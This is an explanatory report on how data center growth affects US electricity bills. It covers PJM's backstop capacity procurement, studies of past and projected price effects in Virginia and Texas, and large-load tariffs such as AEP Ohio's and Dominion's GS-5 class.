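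PJM filed its plan around the beginning of August. On September 29 FERC accepted most of it but suspended it for five months, mainly over how PJM would divide the cost. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* that PJM had meant to start taking offers the next day.

PJM submitted a revised plan on October 29. Under the plan, PJM would take bids from March 1 to March 28, 2027, and announce the results on May 10 (PJM, 2026). Contracts would last up to 15 years, at an average price of no more than $555 per MW-day. Buying the full 6,831 MW at that price would cost $1.4 billion a year, or about $21 billion over 15 years. PJM would buy less if data centers signed enough contracts of their own with new plants.

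Each utility would report how much firm large-load demand it expects to add between summer 2026 and 2028/29, and PJM would charge the electricity suppliers in each zone according to that zone's share of the total. If one zone had 40 percent of the growth, its suppliers would pay about $550 million of the $1.4 billion annual cost. This would protect households in zones without new data centers much better than the normal auction does.

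Households in the zone with the data centers have less protection, because their state regulator decides how to divide the charge, as it does with transmission costs. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM said the plan's success depends on states preventing cost shifts. The Department of Energy sought the same result in October, when it urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation they need (*Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026).

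PJM's backstop purchase may be very small. After utilities lowered their large-load forecasts, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought it could be as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At the maximum price, that would cost about $128 million a year. Some projects may have been canceled or delayed, and utilities have a new reason to forecast cautiously because every megawatt they report as firm would bring a 15-year charge to their zone. Customers will still pay the price set in the July auction, which used the older, higher forecast.

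FERC still has to approve the revisions. It normally has 60 days to act on a filing like this one, so a decision would be due by late December.

### Making data centers bring their own supply

The market monitor wants to take new data centers out of the shared auction. The data centers would sign contracts for their own generation, and PJM would hold separate auctions for those that couldn't, offering 15-year contracts. In the earlier example, the data centers would pay $300 per MW-day for their 2,000 MW, or $219 million a year. Everyone else would keep paying $50 per MW-day and avoid the other $9.1 billion.

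It would also shift the risk of a bad forecast to data center owners. If the data centers never opened, their owners would still be bound by the contracts, and PJM wouldn't have bought capacity for them with other customers' money. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, told Utility Dive that under PJM's current rules, technology companies can't keep their White House pledge to protect consumers, because one shared auction sets the same higher price for everyone.

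The supply has to be new for this to work. If a data center signs a contract with an existing nuclear plant, that plant no longer offers its capacity to other customers, and PJM has to replace it with something more expensive. New plants avoid the problem, but the data center will usually want power before they are ready. Until then, it could run on the condition that it cuts its use when supplies are short, though in October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for such cuts.

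PJM hasn't adopted the separate auctions the monitor proposed. It encourages data center companies to sign contracts voluntarily, and some are doing so. In October, Google and the power company Constellation agreed to a deal for 890 MW of new nuclear capacity, according to Gayed (2026) in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*. That is more than all the new generation that cleared in the July auction, but only about a seventh of the year's growth in PJM's peak forecast.

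## What studies find about data centers and electricity bills

American data centers don't appear to have raised average state electricity prices up to 2024, and may have lowered them slightly. But in June 2025, customers in PJM's region began paying much higher capacity prices, which the market monitor attributes largely to data centers. Models of Virginia and Texas project that further data center growth will add $10 to $40 to a household's monthly bill for 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh).

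These findings conflict less than they seem to, because most of the country had spare capacity in its power plants and lines up to 2024, while the projections are for places that would have to build much more.

### Prices up to 2024

Average American electricity prices rose by 23 percent between 2019 and 2024, about as fast as other prices, according to *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025). Adjusted for inflation, prices fell in 31 of the 48 contiguous states and rose in the other 17.

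The group, mostly from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and funded by the US Department of Energy, looked for what the states with rising prices had in common. They ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Their eight factors included growth in electricity use, rooftop solar and exposure to natural gas prices. Electricity use growth of 10 percent over the five years tended to leave a state's average price about 0.6 cents per kWh lower than it would otherwise have been.

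Most of the extra spending went on replacing old lines and equipment, which utilities would have had to do anyway. In states where electricity sales were growing, utilities could spread that cost over more kilowatt-hours.

This result is limited evidence about how data centers affect household bills, because it covers all growth in electricity demand, including from new factories and new residents. When Wiser and colleagues looked at residential prices alone, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. Commercial customers led the growth in this period, and the researchers note that cost allocation has tended to favor large customers. Growth may therefore have lowered the average price mainly by lowering what businesses paid.

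Low prices may also attract data centers, because a company has good reason to build in a state where it expects electricity to stay cheap. A simple comparison of states would then wrongly suggest that data centers had lowered the prices.

### A test of cause and effect

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to get around this problem with the 1947 plan for the interstate highway system. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow highways, and data centers tend to follow the cables. The length of highway planned for a state in 1947 therefore helps predict how many data centers it has now, but recent electricity prices can't have affected it. The researchers used this length as what economists call an instrumental variable, to estimate how much of the difference in prices between states was caused by data centers.

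One study estimates that from 2015 to 2024, every 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by about 0.4 percent. By its measure, capacity in the average customer's state grew by 160 percent from 2019 to 2024, which it estimates cut rates by 6 percent. That would save $90 on a $1,500 annual bill.

The 6 percent figure is probably too high because it applies an estimate from the full ten years to growth in the last five. The estimated effect was half as large when the researchers used only data from 2019 to 2024, so the same growth would have cut rates by about 3 percent. The full-period estimate is also very uncertain, and a 10 percent increase in capacity could have lowered prices by anywhere from 0.14 to 1.2 percent. Without the highway data, a comparison of changes within each state gives almost no effect, about 0.03 percent.

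The method also assumes that highways planned in 1947 affect today's electricity prices only through data centers, once the researchers account for population and the size of the economy. Nobody can fully test this assumption. Highways also attract warehouses and factories, and a state with long highways may have more cheap land for wind farms. Either could lower prices without any data centers. Because the length of the highways planned in 1947 is fixed, the method has to compare different states in the same region. Texas, one of the biggest data center markets, is a region of its own in the study, so it contributes almost nothing to the estimate.

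Watten and Blanford work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets most of its funding from utilities, and utilities profit when demand grows. Even so, their study is the most direct attempt so far to measure how data centers affected household electricity prices nationwide. It provides good evidence against a large increase before 2025, and weaker evidence that prices fell. Watten and colleagues also found larger savings for households than for businesses, but the Berkeley group's results suggest the opposite, so it is still unclear which customers gained most.

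Charles River Associates' *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about past rates using a simpler method. It looked for the main causes wherever rates had risen and concluded that data centers had triggered increases in only one case. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for investor-owned utilities, commissioned the study (DeCourcey and Saraswat, *US retail electricity rate trends analysis*, 2026). It adds less than the two statistical studies because data centers could still have contributed to increases that had another main cause.

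### Who has paid in Virginia

Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and they use over 20 percent of its electricity. Watten and colleagues show that Virginia's residential prices rose at close to the average rate. If data centers had sharply raised household prices by 2024, the effect should have been easiest to see there.

The most detailed review of who pays in the state comes from JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's legislature, which published its findings in December 2024. It hired the consultancy E3 to work out independently how much of the cost each customer class should bear, and compared the answer with what the utilities were charging. For Dominion, the state's largest utility, the two were close:

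| Customer class | Generation cost: E3 | Generation cost: Dominion | Transmission cost: E3 | Transmission cost: Dominion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 40% | 41% | 53% | 55% |
| Largest customers, including most data centers | 26% | 26% | 18% | 16% |

JLARC concluded that data centers were paying their full cost of service. The remaining differences between what they paid and what it cost to serve them are small but favor data centers. According to E3's figures, the customer class that includes most data centers should have paid about an eighth more for transmission than it did.

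E3's earlier review covered how Dominion divided its costs, but not how high those costs would have been without data centers. To estimate that effect, E3 (2026) modeled Dominion's 2023 residential rates with and without data center growth, in a study paid for by CloudHQ, a data center developer. The results don't include the rise in capacity prices, which reached customers in 2025.

In 2019, before the audit, Dominion also won federal approval for a new way of dividing transmission costs within its zone. The change moved more of these costs to large customers and cut the residential share by about 10 percent. The audit therefore shows that data centers in one state paid their assigned share under fairly recent rules.

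### What changed in 2025

The two statistical studies use data up to 2024, so neither includes the jump in PJM's capacity price. Wiser and colleagues acknowledge that the mid-Atlantic capacity auctions show that growing demand can raise prices sharply in the short term, and they cite a news report of 20 percent increases in New Jersey.

Newer data show electricity prices starting to outpace inflation. Berkeley Lab's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), updated with help from the consultancy Brattle, adds data for 2025. Utility Dive reported that average prices, adjusted for inflation, rose by 2.6 percent from 2024 to 2025 and were 3 percent higher than in 2019. Nearly all of the increase since 2019 therefore came in 2025. Before adjusting for inflation, residential rates have risen by 33 percent since 2019, compared with 26 percent for commercial customers and 27 percent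 for industrial customers.

Data centers did not necessarily cause the one-year rise of 2.6 percent, since gas prices and network spending also changed. The researchers' 2025 article reported that growth had tended to lower prices, but Brattle's *Electricity Price Trends* (2026) is more cautious and describes the relationship as "mixed and uncertain".

### Other causes of rising bills

Several other things have raised electricity prices since 2019, some by much more than any study attributes to data centers. The table gives estimates that Wiser and colleagues made or collected.

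| Cause | Size of the effect | Why it is hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing old local lines and equipment | Investment in distribution rose by about 50% from 2019 to 2023 | Utilities recover the cost over decades |
| Wildfires | 4 to 5 cents per kWh in California, 2019–2024 | The higher figure includes anything else peculiar to California |
| Storms | Temporary surcharges of 1.2 to 3.2 cents at three Florida utilities; 1.8 cents at Maine's largest | States recover the cost in very different ways |
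| Natural gas prices | 0.9 cents in the ten most exposed states, 2021–2023 | Many suppliers buy gas ahead at fixed prices |
| Rooftop solar | 1.1 cents where it grew by 5 percentage points of sales | High prices also encourage people to install solar |
| State renewable energy requirements | 0.4 cents in states that had to add more | Many of the same states have a lot of rooftop solar |

Wildfires are the clearest case. The average electricity price in California rose by 6.2 cents per kWh after inflation, more than twice as much as in any other state. Wildfire costs grew from 1.7 percent of the three big utilities' revenue requirements in 2019 to 17 percent by June 2024. These costs include insurance against claims and work to stop power lines from starting fires.

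Many states credit owners of rooftop solar in a way that raises prices for other customers. Under net metering, a household can subtract the power it sends to the grid from the power it buys. It then pays less towards the network, even though it still needs it at night, and the utility recovers the difference from everyone else. A data center that increases electricity sales has the opposite effect. In California, Maine and Rhode Island, new rooftop solar reduced sales by over 5 percent in five years.

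The statistical model predicts the price change to within 0.5 cents in 38 of the 48 states, so its list of causes accounts for most of the differences between them. It is less reliable at separating one cause from another, because there are only 48 observations and several causes tend to occur in the same states. The model also has no direct measure of old equipment, and the researchers couldn't find a good national measure of storm damage. A modest effect from data centers in a few states could easily be hidden by these larger effects.

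In 2026, the effect of fuel prices on bills may be the hardest to separate from other causes. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) says that the war in Iran has made prices for the rest of the decade more uncertain, and that growing exports of liquefied natural gas will expose American customers more to international prices. The data in all the statistical studies end before the war began.

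Data centers can raise the price of gas, because power plants burn gas to supply them. State comparisons miss this effect, since a higher national gas price raises electricity prices in every state. Watten and colleagues think the effect was small. By their rough calculation, data centers accounted for about 2 percent of American gas use in 2024, and exports tied the American price to a much larger world market. However, they note that the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz has pushed American export terminals to full capacity. The United States can't export more gas until it adds terminals, so the American price now depends more on demand at home. This partly shields American households from the crisis, but each new data center could now affect the gas price more than before.

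### Projections for Virginia

JLARC also had E3 model the power plants and lines that Virginia would need by 2040 and what Dominion's residential customers would pay for them. E3 modeled one scenario in which demand grows without limits and another in which data center growth adds half as much demand.

The auditors consider even the lower scenario difficult to achieve. It would require 80 to 90 percent more generating capacity and 36 percent more transmission capacity into Dominion's zone. A typical household that uses 1,000 kWh a month paid $90 a month for generation and transmission in 2023. In the lower scenario, data centers would add $6 or $7 to that monthly cost by 2030 and $14 by 2040. In the higher scenario, they would add $22 or $23 by 2030 and $33 to $37 by 2040. All amounts are in 2024 dollars.

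Part of the increase in bills comes from customers sharing the cost of new plants and lines that Virginia wouldn't need without data centers. Another part comes from energy prices, which rise for everyone if supply can't keep up with demand. Virginia would also import more power, which would leave its customers more exposed to price spikes elsewhere.

The figures leave out many transmission lines within Dominion's zone, so the full effect of that much growth could be larger. E3 also assumed that utilities and regulators would keep dividing costs as they do now. If they assigned more to data centers, households would pay less, although JLARC doubts that any pricing rule could fully protect households from higher energy prices. Slowing construction in Virginia might do little to limit those prices, because developers could build elsewhere in PJM's region, which would also raise them.

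### A 2026 projection for Texas

In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled what would happen if 371 existing and announced data center projects in Texas were all running by 2030. Together, the projects would draw up to 38.9 GW. The researchers, from Oregon State University and a national laboratory, published the study in November.

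The study first used a model that finds the cheapest combination of new power plants, batteries and transmission lines, and calculates wholesale prices at 182 points on the grid. It then used a more detailed synthetic model of the Texas network, removing one line at a time to see which others would overload. The resulting transmission work would cost $32.4 billion, or $2.7 billion a year. The study divided that cost among customers using the state's four-peak method.

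In the main case, household electricity costs rise by 1.64 cents per kWh. Higher wholesale prices account for 1.12 cents and transmission charges for 0.52 cents. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Increase per kWh | Increase per month at 1,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Main case, with the weather of 2023 | 1.64 cents | $16 |
| Weather of other years, 2019–2022, or 2023 | 1.28 to 2.26 cents | $13 to $23 |
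| Developers can build gas plants beside data centers | 0.92 cents | $9 |
| Data centers pay no share of the new transmission cost | 1.87 cents | $19 |
| Texas's own rule for pricing power when reserves are low, weather of 2019–2022 | About 2.8 to 3.5 cents | $28 to $35 |

The transmission charge is smaller than the wholesale effect partly because data centers pay some of it. They would pay about $0.8 billion of the $2.7 billion a year. The upgrades are all for data centers, so other customers would pay about 70 percent of the cost of work they didn't need. Even if data centers paid the whole amount, households would still face the 1.12 cents from wholesale prices.

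Canceling some of the projects might reduce the price increase less than expected. If only a quarter of the demand arrives, the wholesale part of the increase is still 0.67 cents, or 60 percent of the full effect. Once Texas needs new power plants, wholesale prices have to rise enough to cover their costs, and all buyers in the market face those prices. More data centers require more new plants, but the price needed to cover each plant's costs stays roughly the same.

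The main reason for caution about the 1.64 cents is that it may be too low for a typical year. It comes from the main case, which cuts off the very high prices that occur in a few hours of shortage. When Zhou and colleagues instead imitated the rule Texas uses to raise prices as reserves run low, the wholesale effect fell somewhat for 2023 but rose to between 2.3 and 2.9 cents for each of the other four years (last row of the table).

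Other assumptions make the estimate too high. Developers probably won't build every announced project, and about 8 GW of the total is already running. Leaving out those existing data centers lowers the wholesale part to 0.77 cents. The model covers only May to October, so multiplying the monthly figures by twelve could give the wrong annual total. It reproduced the average Texas price for those months of 2021 almost exactly, but its daily prices matched the real ones poorly. Its finding that wholesale prices could matter more than transmission charges is more reliable than the exact amount it estimates.

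Many Texans buy electricity at a fixed price for a year or more, so they would pay the increase only once they renewed their contracts. Until then, their suppliers would cover it.

### Why growth lowers prices in one place and raises them in another

The studies' results differ, but their economic reasoning is similar. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) concludes that data centers don't necessarily raise electricity prices. Where a system has surplus supply, new demand uses existing plants and lines more fully and can lower the price. Where supply is tight, new demand can trigger investment and raise the price.

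The IEA adds that data centers are riskier than other steady customers because their owners build quickly and their final demand is uncertain. A utility can build too late and leave everyone short of supply, or build too early and sell too little electricity to cover the cost.

The break-even rule for shared lines also applies to the whole cost of supply. Watten and colleagues think serving new demand cost less than the current average price almost everywhere in the years they studied. They warn that this could change because gas turbines, transformers and imported solar panels have become harder to get or more expensive.

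Recent growth was also much slower than developers now plan. The 48 contiguous states added 21.3 GW of data center capacity in the ten years to 2024, while the Texas projection assumes about 31 GW of new capacity in that state alone by 2030. The two studies measure capacity slightly differently, but the difference in growth is large enough that results from the past decade are a poor guide to what would happen in Texas.

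The effect on bills also depends on how a state buys its power. An expensive new plant usually raises bills less where one utility owns the plants and the wires than where generators compete and the most expensive plant can set the price for all of them. Suppose a new data center in a competitive market saves other customers $5 per MWh by sharing network costs, but raises the wholesale price by $10 per MWh. A household that uses 10 MWh a year would then pay $50 more.

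### What statewide averages can hide

A statewide average can easily hide a local increase. Suppose a utility with 5 percent of a state's sales raises its price by 2 cents per kWh to cover network costs for a data center that never opens. A household that uses 10 MWh a year would pay $200 more, but the state's average price would rise by only 0.1 cents per kWh, which is well within the error of the Berkeley model.

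Zhou and colleagues found that the location of new data centers in Texas affected the investment needed more than it affected wholesale electricity prices. When they added 5 GW of data centers at each of six places, the yearly investment needed ranged from $137 million near Austin to $252 million near Childress, in the thinly populated northwest. But the average wholesale price across Texas rose by $4.10 to $4.60 per MWh wherever they put the data centers. Households far from any data center would pay that increase too.

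Costs that cross state lines are a bigger problem for the statistical studies. If data centers in Virginia raise the capacity price by the same amount across PJM's region, a comparison of Virginia with its neighbors will show no effect. If customers in Maryland pay for part of a line that serves Virginia, the comparison could suggest that data centers made electricity cheaper in Virginia. Watten and colleagues tested for effects on neighboring states and found nothing statistically significant, but the highway data predicted data centers in those states too poorly for the test to be conclusive. Records of what individual utilities have charged since June 2025 would be more informative, especially if researchers could separate the capacity charge from the rest of the bill.

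## Tariffs, laws and pledges meant to make data centers pay

If a data center leaves early or never opens, other customers may have to pay the stranded costs. Since 2025, American regulators have responded mainly with large-load tariffs. These price schedules for very large customers often include minimum payments, long contracts and exit fees.

By June 30, 2026, utilities in 37 states had proposed or adopted 104 such tariffs and related service rules, according to the Smart Electric Power Alliance's *What is a Large-Load Tariff?*. State regulators approved 29 tariffs in 2025, about twice as many as in the previous seven years combined, Utility Dive reported. The experts it consulted thought it was too early to know whether the tariffs work.

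### What each term protects against

Stranded costs hurt local communities decades ago, according to CoBank's *The state of large load rate design*. In the 1970s, American utilities were building nuclear plants for growth in demand that never came, and customers later paid for some plants that never ran.

Data centers make the problem worse because a single customer can account for most of a line's use. If a 500 MW data center closes, there may be no other customer nearby to use the grid equipment that served it, whereas a town's substation still serves other customers after a few shops close. A data center's owner can also move computing to another site far more easily than a steelmaker can move a furnace.

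The terms of a large-load tariff cover different parts of this risk:

| Term | What it requires | Risk it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Customers above a set demand must accept the special terms | One customer is big enough to change everyone else's bills |
| Contract length | The customer commits to pay for a set number of years | It leaves before paying for much of the equipment |
| Minimum payment | The customer pays for most of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses less | It needs less power than it asked for |
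| Collateral | The customer provides cash or a guarantee | It goes bankrupt or refuses to pay |
| Exit fee | The customer pays a lump sum to end the contract early | The utility loses years of expected payments |
| Separate customer class | The regulator works out the cost of serving very large customers on their own | An average price hides what they cost |

The terms depend on one another. Developers often set up a separate company for each site, and a minimum payment is worth little if that company has no money and has provided no collateral. A separate rate class lets a regulator see what it costs to serve the largest customers and charge them accordingly, but it doesn't raise anyone's price by itself.

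Berkeley Lab and Brattle reviewed 55 tariffs and similar frameworks in 2026. According to the American Public Power Association, the review found that minimum payments, minimum contract lengths and collateral are established practice, and that exit fees are becoming more common. The median minimum contract length is 12 years in tariffs proposed since 2025, up from five years in earlier ones.

Size thresholds in the sample range from 0.3 to 150 MW, and the average has risen since early 2025 (Martucci, 2026, *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*). A high threshold spares ordinary factories the paperwork. But if the threshold is 100 MW, five 90 MW data centers could avoid the terms, even though together they need almost as much capacity as one 500 MW site.

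### A minimum payment in numbers

Suppose a data center reserves 500 MW, uses only 200 MW and pays a demand charge of $10 per kilowatt a month. If the utility bills only for the power used, it collects $24 million a year (200,000 kilowatts × $10 × 12). If it bills for at least 85 percent of reserved capacity, or 425 MW, it collects $51 million. Without that minimum, other customers could have to make up the $27 million difference.

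The minimum still leaves 15 percent of the reserved capacity unpaid. Billing for all 500 MW would bring in $60 million, $9 million more.

The gap can be larger if the new equipment is expensive. If the utility spends $500 million to serve the data center, the first-year cost is about $50 million, at the same rate as in the earlier examples. The minimum covers that but leaves almost nothing for the existing network. If the equipment costs $1 billion, the minimum leaves $49 million of the first-year cost to other customers.

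The contract is also much shorter than the life of the equipment. If the utility depreciates the $500 million over 40 years, $350 million is still unpaid after a 12-year contract and $325 million after a 14-year one. If the data center leaves after year 12 and nobody else needs the line, other customers owe about $39 million in year 13 and a little less each year after that.

Few technology companies would sign a 40-year contract, but the regulator could instead set a price that pays off the works within 12 years. At a 7.5 percent return, that takes equal payments of about $65 million a year, before operating costs and taxes. The demand charge would have to be about $12.70 per kilowatt instead of $10. Paying that full charge for 40 years would be unfair to the data center, so the regulator could lower it after year 12.

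Even a perfect minimum payment for the network would not protect households from higher wholesale and capacity prices.

### AEP Ohio's tariff

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped signing up new data centers around Columbus in 2023 because the transmission lines into the area had no capacity left. In May 2024 it asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio to approve a tariff just for data centers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others backed a rival settlement. The commission chose the one AEP Ohio had reached with the commission's staff, the state consumer advocate, Walmart and others, according to the commission's *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff* (2025).

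AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* took effect in July 2025 and applies to new data centers and expansions of at least 25 MW. The owner can take up to four years to reach full power and then has to stay under contract for another eight, for a total of up to 12 years. AEP Ohio counts sites with common ownership together, so an owner can't avoid the 25 MW minimum by splitting a 60 MW project into three smaller ones.

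The minimum payment reaches 85 percent of reserved capacity only for larger sites. A data center that reserves 25 MW pays for at least 15 MW, or 60 percent. The share rises to 77 percent at 75 MW and 85 percent at about 117 MW. If 85 percent of the data center's highest demand in the past 11 months exceeds this minimum, it pays for at least that amount instead.

During the build-up, an owner has to reserve at least 50 percent of its final capacity in the first year, 65 percent in the second, 80 percent in the third and 90 percent in the fourth. For the 500 MW data center above, the yearly minimum would start at $25.5 million and reach $51 million in year five. The owner would pay at least $145 million over the first four years, while $500 million of works would cost about $194 million over the same period. Later payments would make up most of the gap if the data center stayed.

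Over 12 years, the minimum payments come to $553 million. The owner has to provide collateral for half of that, or about $277 million, when it signs. AEP Ohio waives the collateral for a customer with a strong credit rating and cash of more than ten times the collateral, here about $2.8 billion. The largest technology companies could qualify, but a small developer would need a guarantee from a bank or a wealthy partner.

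The owner can't leave the contract until five years after the build-up ends, and it must then pay an exit fee equal to 36 months of minimum charges, or $153 million in this example. With a four-year build-up, the earliest exit comes after year nine, when three years of the contract remain, so the fee equals the minimum charges the owner would have owed by staying.

A data center owner that needs less power can ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to a quarter of the owner's capacity to another, but neither side may pay the other more than the cost of the transfer. This removes the profit from reserving capacity just to sell it, which British developers have been able to do.

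Under a separate agreement covering the period before the data center opens, an owner that cancels or delays by more than a year must reimburse AEP Ohio for the full cost of the local works. The agreement doesn't cover the big regional lines. AEP Ohio's plans rely on a proposed 765-kilovolt line from Indiana, and PJM would charge customers across the region for part of it even if the data centers failed.

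### What happened to the queue

Before the tariff, about 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio for a total of more than 30,000 MW, three times New York City's peak demand according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. The tariff required applicants to show that they controlled a site and to pay $10,000 to $100,000 for a study. By the September 2025 deadline, AEP Ohio had received requests for 36 sites that would draw 13,023 MW in total.

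The utility then offered these customers contracts. By February 2026 they had signed for 5,642 MW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks*. AEP Ohio says this shows that the tariff separates real projects from speculative ones.

The tariff probably caused much of the first fall, from 30,000 MW to 13,023 MW. A serious developer can easily afford a $100,000 fee, so the applicants who dropped out at that stage were either not serious or unwilling to accept the contract they would later have to sign.

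The second fall is harder to interpret. In a November 2025 letter, AEP Ohio (2025) told customers that it couldn't serve any of the 36 sites until a new regional line was ready, around the end of 2031. A third of the load would have to wait for another line, which AEP Ohio tentatively expected in 2033. A developer with real customers could reasonably have left because of these dates, even if it didn't object to the tariff.

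The smaller total may still have saved other customers money. AEP Ohio had calculated that the first regional line would let it serve about 5,450 MW of the new data centers in central Ohio, and the contracts signed there total 4,842 MW. If other utilities' data centers in the area don't grow faster than AEP Ohio assumed, the second line might not be needed for now. AEP Ohio passes the signed total to PJM for its planning, so a tariff that removes weak projects early can prevent stranded costs that a minimum payment would only partly cover.

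Most of AEP Ohio's contracted data center demand isn't subject to the new terms. The utility exempted customers who signed contracts before the tariff took effect. Those contracts cover 12,219 MW, more than two-thirds of the current total of 17,861 MW.

### Virginia's new class for the largest customers

Virginia's State Corporation Commission approved similar protections for Dominion's customers on November 25, 2025. The new rate class, GS-5, starts on January 1, 2027, and covers customers that demand at least 25 MW, according to WYDaily (2025). EPRI reports that Dominion had also proposed a minimum load factor of 75 percent, which means a customer's average use would have to be at least three-quarters of its highest use. Data centers easily meet that requirement, but many factories don't.

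| | AEP Ohio | Dominion GS-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Data centers of at least 25 MW | Any customer of at least 25 MW that uses power steadily enough |
| Minimum for the network | 60% to 85% of reserved capacity, depending on size | 85% |
| Minimum for power plants | None | 60% |
| Contract | Up to 12 years | 14 years |
| Existing data centers | Exempt when the tariff began | Included in the class |

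A state official told legislators that the GS‑5 rate class includes existing customers as well as new ones, according to Citizen Portal's *State Corporation Commission orders new GS‑5 rate class for large data‑center customers*. This matters more in Virginia than it would elsewhere, because the state already has so many data centers. The article gives the contract length as 14 years, but that contract was proposed for new customers only, so an existing data center may still be able to leave sooner.

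Dominion has a minimum for power plants because it owns many of them and recovers their cost through its rates. Ohio law doesn't let AEP Ohio own power plants, so its tariff can't protect other customers from their cost. Under Dominion's 60 percent minimum, the 500 MW data center in the example would pay for 300 MW of generating capacity even if it used only 200 MW. This minimum is lower than the one for the network, which may be reasonable because Dominion can sell spare electricity to other buyers in PJM but can't sell spare capacity on a line that leads to one site.

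Mark Christie, a former chair of both FERC and the Virginia commission, called the decision "very important" in E&E News' *Virginia to treat data centers differently on the grid*. The Southern Environmental Law Center also welcomed the stronger financial requirements in *Dominion customers to see rate increase* (2025), although the same order raised household bills.

Other groups pointed to what the commission left undecided. Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) notes that Dominion only has to present a plan for dividing the cost of power plants in its 2027 rate case. The Piedmont Environmental Council had wanted data centers to pay for the transmission lines that directly serve their campuses, and its president said this would have brought households the most immediate relief.

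This criticism is justified. A minimum payment makes a data center pay most of its assigned share even if it uses less power, but it doesn't correct a share that is too small. For example, if a data center's share covers only half the cost of a line built for it, the 85 percent minimum guarantees only 42.5 percent of the cost. However, the state's 2024 audit found that Dominion's overall division of costs was about right.

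### Newer rules in Ohio, Tennessee and Malaysia

Ohio has added to its rules for data centers twice in 2026. In April, the state utilities commission let AEP Ohio set a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centers on top of the existing tariff, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026).

In August it approved protections against a risk from energy prices. Ohio customers can choose their own electricity supplier, and AEP Ohio buys a default supply at auction for those who don't. A data center whose supplier becomes too expensive could switch to the default supply. AEP Ohio might then have to buy hundreds of megawatts at short notice when prices are high, and households on the default rate would share the cost. Auction bidders might also raise their prices in advance to cover that possibility.

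Under the new rules, a data center has to give 180 days' notice before it returns. AEP Ohio then buys electricity for the data center separately and charges it the whole cost, according to the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *PUCO sets process to protect AEP Ohio customers* (2026). This shields households from the cost of the data center's own electricity, but not from the higher market price that the extra demand can cause.

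The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, also has a new large-load tariff. In November it announced a $1.7 billion data center deal under the tariff, according to DiGangi (2026) in *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*. The deal is some evidence that a special tariff doesn't drive every large customer away.

Malaysia, one of Asia's fastest-growing data center markets, has relied more on its ordinary electricity tariff. In July 2025 Tenaga Nasional, which supplies the Malay Peninsula, introduced a tariff that groups business customers by voltage and charges separately for energy, capacity and the network. Analysts expected data centers' bills to rise by roughly 10 to 14 percent. But a data center pays the higher prices only once it is running, whereas a minimum payment secured by collateral brings in money even if the site never opens.

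### Are the terms unfair or too strict?

Manufacturers argue that AEP Ohio's tariff discriminates against one industry. They and other heavy electricity users have appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). The Ohio Manufacturers' Association asked which type of business is "next on the utility's chopping block". The rival settlement would have applied to all very large users, with a 50 MW threshold, lower minimum payments and an easier exit, according to News From The States.

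Regulators can generally treat a customer differently if it costs more to serve or poses a greater risk. The Ohio commission concluded that data centers bring industry-wide risks that other customers don't. One reason to agree is that many data centers depend on demand for the same product. If spending on AI fell sharply, several could close at once, whereas an aluminum smelter and a car factory would be less likely to close in the same year.

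But a 100 MW factory can also close and leave an expensive substation behind. Virginia's approach is easier to defend because it assigns customers to the class by how much power they use and how steadily they use it, regardless of industry.

The manufacturers also said that AEP Ohio had offered no concrete evidence for the 30,000 MW of demand it used to justify the tariff. The queue later shrank, which proved them right about the forecast but also strengthened the case for the tariff, because without one AEP Ohio might have planned lines for much more demand than was coming.

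In *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025), the Ohio Manufacturers' Association complains about the minimum payments, pointing out that AEP's managers told investors that contractual minimums were helping to raise revenue. Whether other customers benefit depends on how the regulator sets prices. If the utility updates its prices every year, the extra $27 million in the example reduces what they pay. If prices stay fixed until the next rate case, its shareholders can keep the money for several years.

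The association's expert also testified that the tariff could create "several billion dollars in new costs to customers". Those costs seem unlikely to come from the minimum payments, since data centers pay them. They could arise if guaranteed revenue made AEP Ohio less careful about what it built. A commission can guard against that by reviewing the lines as well as the contracts.

Strict terms could also deter investment, although the yearly payments are small for a large company. If the 500 MW data center costs $10 billion to build, the extra $27 million a year for unused capacity is less than 0.3 percent of the construction cost. Collateral is a bigger obstacle, particularly for small developers, who have to secure a $277 million guarantee before they have any income from the site. Strict terms would probably reduce the number of small developers and give the biggest technology companies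 a larger share of projects, while total construction may change much less.

A state that sets stricter terms than its neighbors could lose projects to them. Its customers would then lose the data centers' payments toward the existing network, and could still pay higher capacity prices if both states are in PJM. This is one argument for statewide or national legislation.

### State laws and bills in Congress

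Oregon was one of the first states to require by law that data centers be treated separately from other electricity customers. Its POWER Act, signed in June 2025, applies to data centers and cryptocurrency miners that use more than 20 MW. The state's utility commission must put them in their own customer class and assign that class the costs of serving it. They must also sign contracts of at least ten years that commit them to a minimum payment.

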